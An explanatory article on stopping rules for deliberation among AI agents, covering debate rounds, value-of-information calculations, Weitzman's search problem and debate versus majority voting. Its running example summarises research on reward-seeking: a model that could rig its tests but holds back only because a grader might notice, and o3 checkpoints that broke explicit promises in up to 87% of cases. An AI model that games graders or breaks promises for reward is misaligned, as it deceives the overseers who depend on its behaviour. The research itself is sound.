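# Stopping rules for deliberation among AI agents on open research questions

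## What a stopping rule has to decide

A stopping rule determines, from the observations so far, whether a process should continue or stop. Medical researchers use such rules to end a clinical trial early when interim results are clear enough. A gambler follows one by playing exactly five games of roulette, or by playing until the money is gone. "Quit at the moment of greatest winnings" is not a stopping rule, because nobody can recognise that moment without seeing the later games. "Stop when the discussion has reached its best answer" fails for the same reason, so a designer has to replace it with a condition that a program can check during the discussion.

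An AI agent is a language model (a program that generates text) that works through a task in many steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a place to run code. Several agents can argue about a question, look for evidence or work on a problem together. Unlike a human committee, which adjourns when its members tire, agents keep producing replies for as long as somebody pays to run them, so somebody has to set the conditions for stopping in advance.

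### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. Several copies of a language model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers, with an instruction to use them as advice and give an updated answer, and the exchange can repeat. A round is one pass in which every agent reads the others' latest messages and may revise its position. The harness, the ordinary program around the agents, passes messages between them, counts the model calls and finally combines the agents' positions into one result.

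One of their illustrations is a sum about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answered 225 gems and the other 595, which is right. After reading each other, the first agent moved to 560, still miscounting the emeralds, and the second stayed at 595. After one more exchange both gave 595. A harness with a limit of one exchange would have ended up with two different numbers and no majority. (Du and colleagues label the first answers "round 1", so their counts of rounds may run one higher than a count of exchanges.)

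*ARLArena* (2026) gives a more formal version. An odd number N of agents each produce a first answer from the task alone. If more than half give the same answer, that answer is the result and there is no debate. Otherwise the agents debate for up to T_max rounds, and in each round every agent sees the distinct answers from the previous round and the reasoning behind them. N is odd to prevent ties, but this works only when there are two candidate answers, since five agents can still split two, two and one.

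A system can turn the agents' positions into a result by counting votes, or it can use a judge. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) describes a system in which two debaters take opposing sides and a third model acts as judge. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If it has, the debate ends. If the debate reaches the round limit first, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

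That judge has two jobs, choosing when to stop and choosing what to answer, and skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) tests the two jobs separately, using debaters built on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of inference, a trained moderator that did both jobs reached 72.0% accuracy. When the moderator chose only the answer, after a fixed three rounds, accuracy was 62.0%. When it chose only when to stop, and a majority vote supplied the answer, accuracy was 66.2%. The gaps were smaller on some other benchmarks. On one set of competition problems, a moderator that chose only when to stop did as well as the full version once a judge model replaced the vote.

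Early systems mostly ran under small fixed limits on the number of rounds. Du and colleagues used three agents and two rounds for most of their experiments to limit computation; when they tried longer debates on arithmetic, accuracy levelled off at about four rounds. Liang and colleagues allowed up to three rounds, but their judge could end a debate sooner and usually did so after one. Morandi (2026) writes in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* that all the earlier work fixed the number of rounds, which overlooks Liang and colleagues' judge. Still, limits were normally chosen to save computation, without estimating how much a further round would help on the question at hand.

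### How agents search for evidence

*CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles: reasoning about what it has, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. The second role includes the decision to stop, which the agent faces again each time results come back. This can happen many times in one task. For example, *SciLENS* (2026), a system that gathers and synthesises scientific evidence, made about 48 tool calls per task at the start of its training.

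A search brings in documents or measurements that no agent had before, while a debate without a search can only rework what the agents already know or have already found. That reworking can help a good deal when one of them has made a mistake, as with the emeralds.

### The example: does varied training make a model seek reward?

Suppose that five agents receive this question: does training a language model on more varied tasks make it seek reward more?

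The training in question is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, two things that people confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that score highly but that the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would score highly and acting on it. A model that could rig its own software tests, but holds back because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it, so it behaves well but not for the reason the designers wanted.

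The literature available to the agents is small and unsettled. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then measure how far the copies' behaviour differs. They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise in 87% of cases after training on documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% after training on documents claiming that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. The comparison does not separate the effect of longer training from that of more varied training.

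In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but found no such effect. vigji did not vary the mix of tasks either.

The blog post *Physics of RL* addresses variety with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking prevails as the number of training environments grows, if it gives an advantage in skill on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The author calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so the agents would have both a hypothesis and a vocabulary for the problem.

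They can also run small experiments. *Physics of RL* sketches a series in which experimenters fine-tune a model so that it sometimes reasons about its grader, train it on single environments and then on larger subsets, and check whether reward-seeking takes over from a weaker start when the subset is larger. One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows a model's internal features through just 20 steps of reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems.

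A developer is about to start a training run with a much wider mix of tasks than its last one, and how it proceeds depends on the answer. It can start as planned, or first build in tests for reward-seeking at several points of the run, which costs money and delays the start.

### Three decisions that look like one

"Are the agents finished?" can refer to the debate, to the search for evidence, or to the whole attempt at the problem.

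Ending the debate means that the five agents stop exchanging messages. Suppose three of them think the Olmo result is weak evidence about larger models, and two think it is strong evidence against the hypothesis. All five have read the same pages and heard the other side's arguments. Another round may well repeat those arguments, while a training experiment could give both sides a reason to change their minds. In this case, the agents should end the debate but continue the search.

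Conversely, the agents may have found everything relevant that they can with their resources, while one of them still confuses the length of training with its variety. They should then stop searching, but another round of discussion would be useful and take few resources.

Giving up is a judgement about the problem. The agents might find that no model small enough for their budget reasons about its grader much as o3 does, so nothing they can run is relevant to the developer's case. Their evidence is mostly a record of failed attempts, which is hard to interpret because it fits both a hopeless problem and one that the next attempt would solve. A single limit on the number of calls treats all three decisions alike, so it can end a productive search because a long debate used up the calls.

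### Four ways to end

The simplest way for a deliberation to end is for the agents or a judge to settle on an answer, which the harness then reports. This does not guarantee that the answer is correct. Du and colleagues saw debates converge on wrong answers that the agents then confidently affirmed, and *From Debate to Decision* (2026) starts from the observation that unanimous answers can be wrong.

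A declared disagreement is a finding that the agents hold different positions and that more discussion is not moving them. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) has agents play a jury and declares a hung jury after three consecutive votes in which no juror changes sides, a stretch of 36 turns. Sessions also have a separate limit of 150 turns, but most end well before it. The paper takes a hung jury to reflect genuine impasse, which is a little strong, because how soon a jury hangs evidently depends partly on the model and its instructions, as well as on the merits of the case. An instruction to be open-minded tripled the rate at which Llama-4-Scout jurors changed their votes but had no effect on GPT-4o jurors, though there were only three runs per condition.

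Deferral means stopping without an answer and reporting what is unresolved and what evidence would help. After each round, the rule in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) uses similar past debates to estimate a lower bound on the current answer's reliability. If the bound is high enough, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise it runs another round, or sends the case to a human reviewer if no rounds remain.

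The remaining ending is a cap, a fixed upper limit on rounds, calls, time or money. Reaching a cap doesn't show whether the question is settled. Morandi's algorithm therefore labels every result as consensus, no consensus or capped, so that nobody mistakes a best guess at the limit for a settled answer. In the reward-seeking case, the developer would have reason to treat the endings differently. It could learn where the doubt lies from "Three to two, divided over whether Olmo is informative", and which experiment to run from "Unresolved; compare one task family with ten at equal training length". It would learn almost nothing from "Stopped after eight rounds", and the harness should not present that result as one of the others.

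### Two errors, and what they cost

A rule stops deliberation too early if continuing would have improved the result enough to justify the extra work. It stops too late if the agents keep going when more work improves the result too little to justify it, or makes the result worse, as happened when Liang and colleagues forced translation debates to continue.

Both errors differ from giving a wrong answer. If five agents agree on something false and ten more rounds would not change their answer, stopping at once is right, and the remedy is better evidence or different agents. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer* bounds yet another quantity, the probability that the system acts and is wrong. A system can meet any such bound by deferring every case, which leaves all the work to human reviewers.

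Stopping too late is also easier to notice than stopping too early, because the extra rounds appear on the bill, while nobody sees the rounds that an early stop prevented. A designer who looks only at costs will therefore drift towards stopping sooner.

Part of the cost is tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. In one round among five agents, each reads four messages, so the models process twenty messages before any agent writes a new one. Debate also takes more machine time. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, Morandi's three agents took 12 seconds and 3 calls per question for a plain vote, and 52.5 seconds and 15 calls for a five-round debate, with no measurable gain in accuracy. An adaptive rule that nearly always ran to its limit of eight rounds took 116 seconds and 32 calls, partly because it also called a judge after every round.

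Human attention is scarcer than either. When agents defer or declare a disagreement, a person has to review it, and a long transcript takes longer to check than a short one. Deliberation also delays whatever depends on the answer. The delay doesn't matter on a benchmark, but it may cost a developer with a training run on hold more than everything the agents spend.

### What an open question takes away

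An open research question has no answer key when it is asked, so nobody can score the agents' answer when they stop or check afterwards whether one more round would have corrected it. The lack of a key also affects stopping rules that seem not to need one. Morandi's rule, for example, uses a consensus score, a number from 0 to 1 that a judge model gives for how closely the agents' positions agree. To learn what a given score meant, Morandi needed the correct answers to 40 questions per benchmark, so that the scores of debates that ended correctly could be compared with those of debates that ended wrongly.

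Open research questions often have no known set of possible answers either. MMLU questions come with a few options, so a program can count the votes for each. *From Debate to Decision* relies on such options more heavily, because its agents state a probability for each one and the method returns a set that contains the correct option with a chosen probability. That guarantee holds for a round fixed in advance and does not automatically extend to a rule that picks the round based on how the debate is going. When Du and colleagues had agents write biographies, they left out the majority-vote comparison because the responses were not easily comparable. The five agents will have the same trouble, since "Yes, if reward-seeking carries over between tasks" and "only in models that already reason about graders" might be one position or two. The agents may also interpret the question differently,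 because Meinke defines reward-seeking by the model's reasoning, while Højmark and colleagues measure how far its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

The third thing lost is the assurance that an answer can be found. Every scored benchmark question has an answer, and an abstention scores no better than an error, so deferring or giving up can never improve the score of a rule judged only on accuracy. On an open question, either may be the correct way to end the deliberation.

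These losses are reasons to doubt that a rule tuned on benchmarks will work elsewhere, and there is direct evidence that the same kind of rule can behave very differently even on two benchmarks. Morandi ran one kind of rule, with the same agents, judge and error targets, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fitting it separately to each. Debates ended after a single round on 98% of GSM8K questions but ran to the cap on 99.5% of MMLU questions. The judge's scores explain the difference. On GSM8K they averaged 0.85 for debates that ended correctly and 0.38 for those that ended wrongly. The lower figure probably rests on very few cases, because at the 99% accuracy of the full debates, 40 questions would yield less than one wrong outcome on average. On MMLU the scores averaged 0.93 for correct debates and 0.95 for wrong ones, so the agents agreed just as firmly when they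 were wrong.

Morandi could discover this because both benchmarks come with answers. If the MMLU questions had been open, a designer using the settings from GSM8K would have seen high consensus scores and early stops, and could not have told from the debates that the scores no longer indicated correct answers.

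## How to price one more round

The value of another round depends on what somebody will do with the answer. The developer with the wider training mix can start its run as planned or first build in tests for reward-seeking. Suppose the tests cost $40,000, including the delay, and would avoid the entire $200,000 cost of repairing unnoticed reward-seeking later. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the wider mix will produce reward-seeking, skipping the tests costs $100,000 on average, so it builds them.

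The agents now propose an experiment that gives the right verdict nine times out of ten, whichever answer is true. Half the time the verdict will be "yes", and the developer will build the tests, as it would have done anyway. The other half of the time it will be "no", which lowers the chance of reward-seeking to 10%. Skipping the tests then costs $20,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for building them. The experiment therefore saves $20,000 half the time, which makes it worth $10,000. The agents should run it if it costs less than that.

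If the tests cost only $10,000, the developer would build them even after a "no", because a 10% chance of a $200,000 repair has an expected cost of $20,000. The experiment would be just as informative but worth nothing, since neither answer could change the decision.

### The basic rule

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from an observation, before its cost is subtracted. If U(a) is the payoff from action a, and e is the still unknown result of further work, then

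value of e = E[ max over a of E(U(a) | e) ] − max over a of E(U(a))

The value of one more round is the expected payoff of the best decision after the round, averaged over the results it might produce, minus the expected payoff of the best decision now. The round is worth running if this value exceeds its cost c. The value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result and make the decision they would have made without it.

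Howard (1966) showed how to calculate the value of information that comes from outside, such as a measurement. Russell and Wefald (1991) developed the corresponding theory for computation, in which a reasoner works out more of what its existing knowledge implies without learning anything new about the world. For a group of agents, a search result is information in Howard's sense, and a round of debate without a search is a computation. The same formula gives the value of both, because either can matter only by changing what somebody does.

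The formula covers a single piece of work, after which the decision-maker must choose. Agents can usually go on after seeing a result. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, handle this by treating deliberation as a sequence of choices. At each point the reasoner either pays c for another computation or stops and takes the action that looks best. If s stands for the results so far, U(s) for the expected payoff of the best action given those results, and s′ for the results after one more step, the value of being in position s is

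V(s) = max { U(s), −c + E[V(s′)] }

This is a Bellman equation, the standard tool for decisions made in sequence. V appears on both sides because the same choice comes up again after the next step. The rule is to stop when the first term in the braces is at least as large as the second.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

Suppose the agents are running small replications of an experiment on a yes-or-no question. Both answers were equally likely at the start. Each replication independently gives the right answer 70% of the time, and the first two have both come back "yes". Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so the odds are now 49 to 9 and the probability of "yes" is about 0.845. A correct decision is worth $1,000, a wrong one is worth nothing, and another replication costs $5.

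One more replication cannot change the decision. A "no" would cancel one of the two "yes" verdicts and leave the belief at 0.70, so "yes" would still be the better choice. The next replication therefore has no value, and a rule that evaluates one step at a time would stop here even if replications cost a cent each. It would already have stopped after the first replication, because a contrary second verdict would only have produced a tie.

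Three more replications would change the decision from "yes" to "no" only if all three results were "no", which has a probability of 0.076. In that case, "no" would have a 70% chance of being right and "yes" a 30% chance, so switching would raise the probability of a correct decision by 0.4. The expected gain from the replications is therefore 0.076 × 0.4 = 0.0304 of a correct decision, worth about $30. They cost $15, so the agents should continue.

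The agents need not buy all three replications at once. Once one returns "yes", the rest of the batch cannot overturn the decision, so a plan that stops at the first "yes" gets the same $30 with about 1.5 replications on average. Solving the Bellman equation gives an even better plan. A short program can do this, because the only part of the history that matters here is the lead, the number of "yes" verdicts minus the number of "no" verdicts. At these prices the agents should continue until one answer leads by five.

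| Plan, starting from two "yes" verdicts | Further replications, on average | Chance of a correct decision | Gain over stopping now, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0.845 | $0 |
| Run one more | 1 | 0.845 | −$5 |
| Run three more as a batch | 3 | 0.875 | $15 |
| Run up to three, stopping at the first "yes" | 1.5 | 0.875 | $23 |
| Continue until one answer leads by five | 8.7 | 0.986 | $97 |

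The one-step calculation undervalues the positions that the next replication can lead to, because it leaves out the agents' option to continue from them. It values the position after a "no" at $700, the expected payoff from stopping there. With the option to continue, that position is worth $930. The position after another "yes" is worth $957 instead of $927.

The best stopping point also depends on the stakes. If a correct decision were worth $100, the best plan would stop at a lead of two, with a belief of 0.845. At $1,000, it would continue until the belief reached 0.986. Many stopping rules take the required confidence as given. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) describes one such algorithm, which samples answers from a model until its confidence passes a preset level. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, applies a similar idea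 to testing language models. The method stops sampling where the estimates are precise or stable enough, and it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials without changing the overall conclusions. A preset threshold suits a measurement that many people will use for different purposes, but for a single decision, the required confidence should be based on the payoff and the cost.

### What the one-step rule is still good for

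Hay and colleagues call the one-step rule the myopic policy and prove two results that make it useful despite its bias. First, if the myopic policy would continue, the optimal policy would too, so a designer can trust a decision to continue. Second, stopping is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and in every position that further work could lead to. The replication case fails the condition in the second result because two contrary verdicts would produce a tie, where one more replication is worth $200.

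They also show that the optimal policy takes, on average, no more further steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. In the replication case, knowing the answer for certain would raise the chance of a correct decision from 0.845 to 1, which is worth $155. At $5 per replication, the optimal plan therefore runs at most 31 more on average. This bound is a convenient first check for a designer because it requires no model of what each step might reveal. But it limits only the average. "Yes" and "no" verdicts can alternate for a long time, so the optimal plan isn't certain to stop within any fixed number of replications.

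Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, measured how much the myopic policy loses in a similar problem. A simulated agent had to predict one of two outcomes, earning 1 point if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a point penalty for each. The researchers trained a policy that estimates the value of continuing as a blend of the value of one more step and the value of perfect information, since the true value should lie between them. Wherever the best policy took more than one observation, the blend scored 7% to 36% better than the myopic policy. It also came within about 5% of the optimum at every penalty they tried.

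The best mixture of the one-step value and the value of perfect information depended on how many points were deducted for evidence. At 0.1 points, the one-step value alone accounted for the true value of continuing, but at 0.001 points the value of perfect information had the larger weight. So the myopic policy, which considers only the next step, does the most harm when steps use few resources and help little individually but a lot together, as with many small experiments. It is optimal when each step improves the decision by less than the one before.

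### The blinkered policy

The Bellman equation is easy to solve when a single lead summarises the evidence, but much harder when there are many options to investigate, because the number of possible positions multiplies. Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. For each option, it finds the best plan, of any length, for investigating that option alone while the estimates for the others stay fixed. With 25 options, this means solving 25 small problems instead of one very large one. The policy then takes the first step of the most valuable plan, or stops if no plan is worth the effort.

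The small problems have a useful property. If the success rate of the option under study could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and the best alternative succeeds half the time, then with simulations that cost 0.005 of a success the best plan never runs more than 47 of them. Each new result moves the estimate less than the last, so eventually no result could be worth its cost. (The replication case has no such limit, because every verdict shifts the odds by the same factor.)

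In simulated choices among 25 options, the blinkered policy outperformed every other policy tested across a wide range of penalties per simulation. The myopic policy soon reached positions where no single simulation could change its choice, so lowering the penalty eventually stopped improving its results.

The method assumes that each computation bears on only one option. That might hold for agents choosing among several training methods, each with its own pilot runs. It doesn't hold for the developer's choice, because whether variety increases reward-seeking affects the payoffs of both starting as planned and building the tests. A debate round fits the assumption even less well, since a single good argument can change the agents' view of every option.

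### Pandora's box

In the replication case, the results are evidence about one answer. In other tasks, each attempt produces a candidate, such as a proof sketch or an experimental design, and only the best one counts. Weitzman (1979) solved this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, where Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward and costs something to open. She can open the boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best reward she has found.

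Weitzman's solution gives every box a threshold t, which he calls its reservation price. Leaving aside delays, it is the number that satisfies

E[ max(X − t, 0) ] = c

where X is the reward in the box and c is the cost of opening it. If the best reward so far is exactly t, then the expected excess over it just pays for opening the box. Pandora should always open the box with the highest threshold next, and stop once her best reward exceeds the threshold of every box still closed.

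Suppose all the boxes are alike and their rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small rewards are common and large ones rare. The expected excess over t is then e^(−t). With c = 0.05, the threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0. One draw in twenty exceeds it, so Pandora expects to open 20 boxes. On average, she gets a reward of 4.0 and pays 1.0, for a net gain of 3.0. A fixed plan of opening exactly 20 boxes and keeping the best reward also costs 1.0 but yields an average reward of only 3.6, because it keeps opening boxes after an early success and stops after 20 failures. A fixed plan would need about 30 boxes to reach an average of 4.0.

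Weitzman's threshold depends on only one further draw, but looking one step ahead is optimal here because Pandora's best reward so far can only rise, and the higher it is, the less the next draw can be expected to add. If one more draw isn't worth making now, no later one will be. The replications were different because it could take three of them together to change a mind. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) describes a similar result by Hammar and colleagues, who treat a model's revision of its own output as a stopping problem and obtain a threshold that does not depend on how many rounds remain.

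When the boxes differ, the best one to open first may not be the one worth most on its own. In one of Weitzman's examples, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to research and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The first is worth far more on its own, but at an interest rate of 10% per period the company should research the second one first. A success would end the search, and after a failure the company could still research the safer technology. By the same reasoning, agents with several approaches to a problem may do well to begin with a long shot, provided that testing it doesn't take too many resources.

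### Learning the threshold from the draws

Weitzman assumed that Pandora knows the distribution of rewards, but someone sampling from a language model does not know it. The usual practice is best-of-N sampling, in which the system generates a fixed number N of responses, scores them with a trained reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) replaces the fixed number with a threshold that the algorithm learns as it samples.

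After a minimum number of responses, the algorithm fits a curve to the scores above the median and uses it to estimate how good the remaining draws might be. It deliberately estimates high, so that a few poor early scores are less likely to end the sampling too soon. It stops when the best response so far exceeds the estimated threshold. Because reward models score some prompts much higher than others, the algorithm first converts each score into an acceptance rate, which approximates the chance that a user would accept the response. It calculates this rate by comparing the response with one at the 99th percentile for the same prompt.

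The tests of the method used 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 responses generated for every combination. In the main efficiency test, the user sets a target acceptance rate and the algorithm works out what score meets it. For targets of 0.75 and above, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than the best-of-N plan with the same average acceptance rate, and the savings grew as the target rose. When both methods used the same number of responses, the algorithm found the higher-scoring one in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings.

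The savings are about as large as we would expect from the exponential example, and the method needs no answer key. But the experiment used the same reward model to decide when to stop and to score the results. It therefore shows that the algorithm finds high-scoring responses with less computation, but does not test whether those responses are more often correct.

### How debate breaks the assumptions

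In Pandora's problem, the searcher keeps every reward she finds, so another draw can cost her money but cannot reduce her best reward. In a debate, the agents replace their positions after each round, and a correct answer can disappear when the agent that held it adopts the others' answer. A round can therefore have negative value even before subtracting its cost, which is impossible for information that a decision-maker is free to ignore. Storing the earlier answers helps only if there is a way to pick out the better one later.

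Rounds also differ in value. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) tests a debate system on optimisation problems stated in words. On one benchmark, the first round raised accuracy from 54.1% to 79.3%. If a correct answer is worth $1,000, that round was worth about $250 per problem. On another benchmark, accuracy kept rising through the third round, but on simpler problems extra rounds could lower it. A designer who assumed the third round would help as much as the first would overpay for it. Average gains also don't distinguish problems where all the agents have made the same mistake from problems where only one agent needs correcting.

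Independence matters more, because both the replication arithmetic and Weitzman's rule depend on it. In the example with two "yes" verdicts, suppose there was a 50% chance, before any replication ran, that they all shared code that makes every later one repeat the first one's verdict. The agreement is then weaker evidence, and the belief in "yes" falls from 0.845 to 0.753. The value of a batch of three more replications falls from $30 to $11, less than its $15 cost, even though there is more doubt to resolve. This is because the two matching verdicts raise the chance of shared code from 50% to about 63%, and if the code is shared, new verdicts would only repeat the first. Running the replications one at a time and stopping at the first "yes" would still be worthwhile, at an average cost of about $6.

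Agents in a debate are dependent in this way by design, since each reads the others' answers before answering again. A third agent that comes round to the majority may have checked the argument or merely deferred to it, and another round is worth very different amounts in the two cases. Weitzman warned that his rule does not readily generalise, and that the best strategy could become very complicated if opening one box changed what Pandora expected from the others.

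A judge's scores partly reflect chance. Suppose that half the variation in the scores comes from the quality of the answer and half from chance, with both following a bell curve. If an answer scores two points above average, its expected quality is only one point above average. A rule that takes the scores at face value will keep adding rounds for improvements that are half luck. On Morandi's MMLU questions, a threshold on the score would not have helped, because debates that ended in wrong answers scored slightly higher than those that ended in correct ones.

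The inputs are also uncertain on an open question. Nobody can look up how often a replication on reward-seeking is right, and the value of the batch of three depends on that figure. If the replications are right 70% of the time, the batch is worth at least the $15 it costs. At 55%, it is worth only about $12 because the verdicts carry so little information, and at 90%, about $8 because two agreeing verdicts have nearly settled the matter. A designer can estimate reliability from past cases with known outcomes, but should then check whether a plausible error in the estimate would change the decision to continue. For a problem that may have no solution, the chance that any draw can succeed is also unknown.

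### Putting a question to a human

The same arithmetic applies when agents can ask a person. Suppose that, after the two "yes" verdicts, the agents can consult an expert who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the replications. If the expert says "no", the agents' belief in "yes" drops to 0.38 and their decision changes. The consultation is worth about $55, so by a one-step calculation the agents should buy it at any lower price. Looking one step ahead works better here than it did for a replication because a single answer can reverse the decision.

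*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds this calculation into an agent that decides whether to ask its user a question or act on what it knows. A language model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want, predicts how the user would answer each candidate question, and re-estimates the probabilities after each imagined answer. The agent looks only one question ahead. It subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each question and asks the one with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

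They tested the method on shopping, choosing flights, and a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the experimenters had tuned those alternatives separately for each task and question cost. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's reported confidence was high enough. The method needs no such tuning, but someone still has to set the value of a correct answer and the cost of a question.

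The two failures occurred when the cost per question was high. In one version of the guessing game, the method earned 5.01 points against 3.65 for the best alternative when a question cost 0.05. At a cost of 0.10, it earned 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it lost 0.96 points, while an agent that asked nothing would have broken even. An agent with accurate probabilities asks only when it expects the answer to be worth more than the question costs, so this loss suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found the model's probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the stakes were higher. This is worrying for research agents, because their questions to experts are expensive and nobody can check their probabilities on the subjects they ask about.

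The fixed cost per question is another simplification, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. A person's tenth interruption of the afternoon is probably more disruptive than the first.

### Paying for the estimate

Working out the value of another round takes resources that could have gone into the round itself. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) includes those resources in its model. In one example, the quality of an answer after t seconds of reasoning is 1 − e^(−0.1t), so it improves quickly at first and then more slowly. The best time to stop is when the gain from another second equals the loss from the delay. If each second of delay subtracts 0.04 from the answer's value, the best time is after 9.2 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If each second subtracts 0.08, the best time falls to 2.2 seconds and the net value to 0.02.

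Horvitz and Breese allowed 0.01 seconds for calculating the stopping time. If the calculation had taken 0.3 seconds, the higher penalty for delay would have cancelled the whole benefit of reasoning, and an immediate answer would have been better. A perfect calculation is usually infeasible anyway. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) cites a proof that, for a general class of problems, choosing the best sequence of computations is harder than the reasoning it is meant to control. Sezener concludes that giving some attention to the value of computation can still be better than ignoring it or calculating it perfectly.

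With language models, the overhead is easy to count in calls. If an agent using Dong and colleagues' method considers four questions with two possible answers each, it re-estimates its probabilities eight times before asking anything, and it needs further calls to predict the answers. That is reasonable before interrupting an expert, but a debate round among five agents takes only five calls, so the calculation could take more calls than the round it was meant to evaluate. Callaway and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from simulations of emergency planning, in which choosing the next weather simulation took milliseconds and running it took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing carefully was worthwhile as long as running the weather simulations took substantially longer than choosing them.

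Letting the model judge by its own sense of effort is easy but unreliable. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe that language models lack an inherent ability to estimate how much computation a task requires, and train them to predict it before they begin. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* cites work by Fan and colleagues (2026) in which reasoning models had to divide a shared token budget among questions worth different numbers of points. The point values had only a weak effect on how the models divided the budget.

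A separate process for making these choices can help. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides which work to do next. With three leading models on four benchmarks, it beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings. It also used more of its budget, so the result supports directing work more carefully but provides little evidence about stopping sooner.

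When steps are cheap, it makes sense to calculate the stopping rule once, in advance. The harness in the replication case can store "stop at a lead of five" for decisions worth $1,000 and "stop at a lead of two" for those worth $100, instead of solving a Bellman equation after every verdict. For an expensive step, such as a training experiment or an hour of an expert's time, a new estimate adds relatively little to the cost, and the agents can report the reliability and payoff they assumed so that the developer can correct them.

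## Whether to hold a debate, and for how many rounds

Once five agents have written their first answers, the harness can start a debate, take a majority vote immediately, or ask each agent to reconsider its own answer without seeing anyone else's. Voting and separate reconsideration both use fewer tokens than a debate, so a stopping rule for debates is worth designing only if debate gives better results than these alternatives.

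### Debate against a vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of having several agents from the effect of letting them talk. Five copies of a small open model answered questions from seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks) and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers took a majority vote on the first answers and again after two, three and five rounds of debate, in which every agent read all the others' answers. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

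| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.769 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.724 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.676 |

The vote was more accurate than debate for both models, and accuracy fell as the debates got longer. With Qwen, the group was slightly less accurate after three rounds of debate than a single agent.

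Most of the vote's average lead for Qwen, however, comes from the arithmetic test, where the vote scored 0.99 and the two-round debate 0.76. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averages 0.732 and the two-round debate 0.734, and debate falls behind only from the third round. For Llama, the vote leads by about 2.5 points even without arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues also tried sending all the answers through one central agent, which made the results worse. With Llama, the group then did worse than a single agent. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 0.943 on school mathematics with a vote and 0.937 to 0.940 with debate. Giving the agents different professional roles helped in medicine, where debate reached 0.842 against 0.824 for the vote, but in school mathematics debate scored at most 0.803 against 0.937 for the vote.

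These comparisons give debate an advantage, because a two-round debate among five agents takes fifteen model calls and the vote takes only five. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question is independently right 60% of the time. A majority vote of five answers is then right 68% of the time, and a vote of fifteen is right 79% of the time. But extra votes help only if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. If each answer is right 40% of the time, going from five votes to fifteen lowers the group's accuracy from 32% to 21%.

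### A model in which debate is neutral

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model. An agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. Whenever the agent reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

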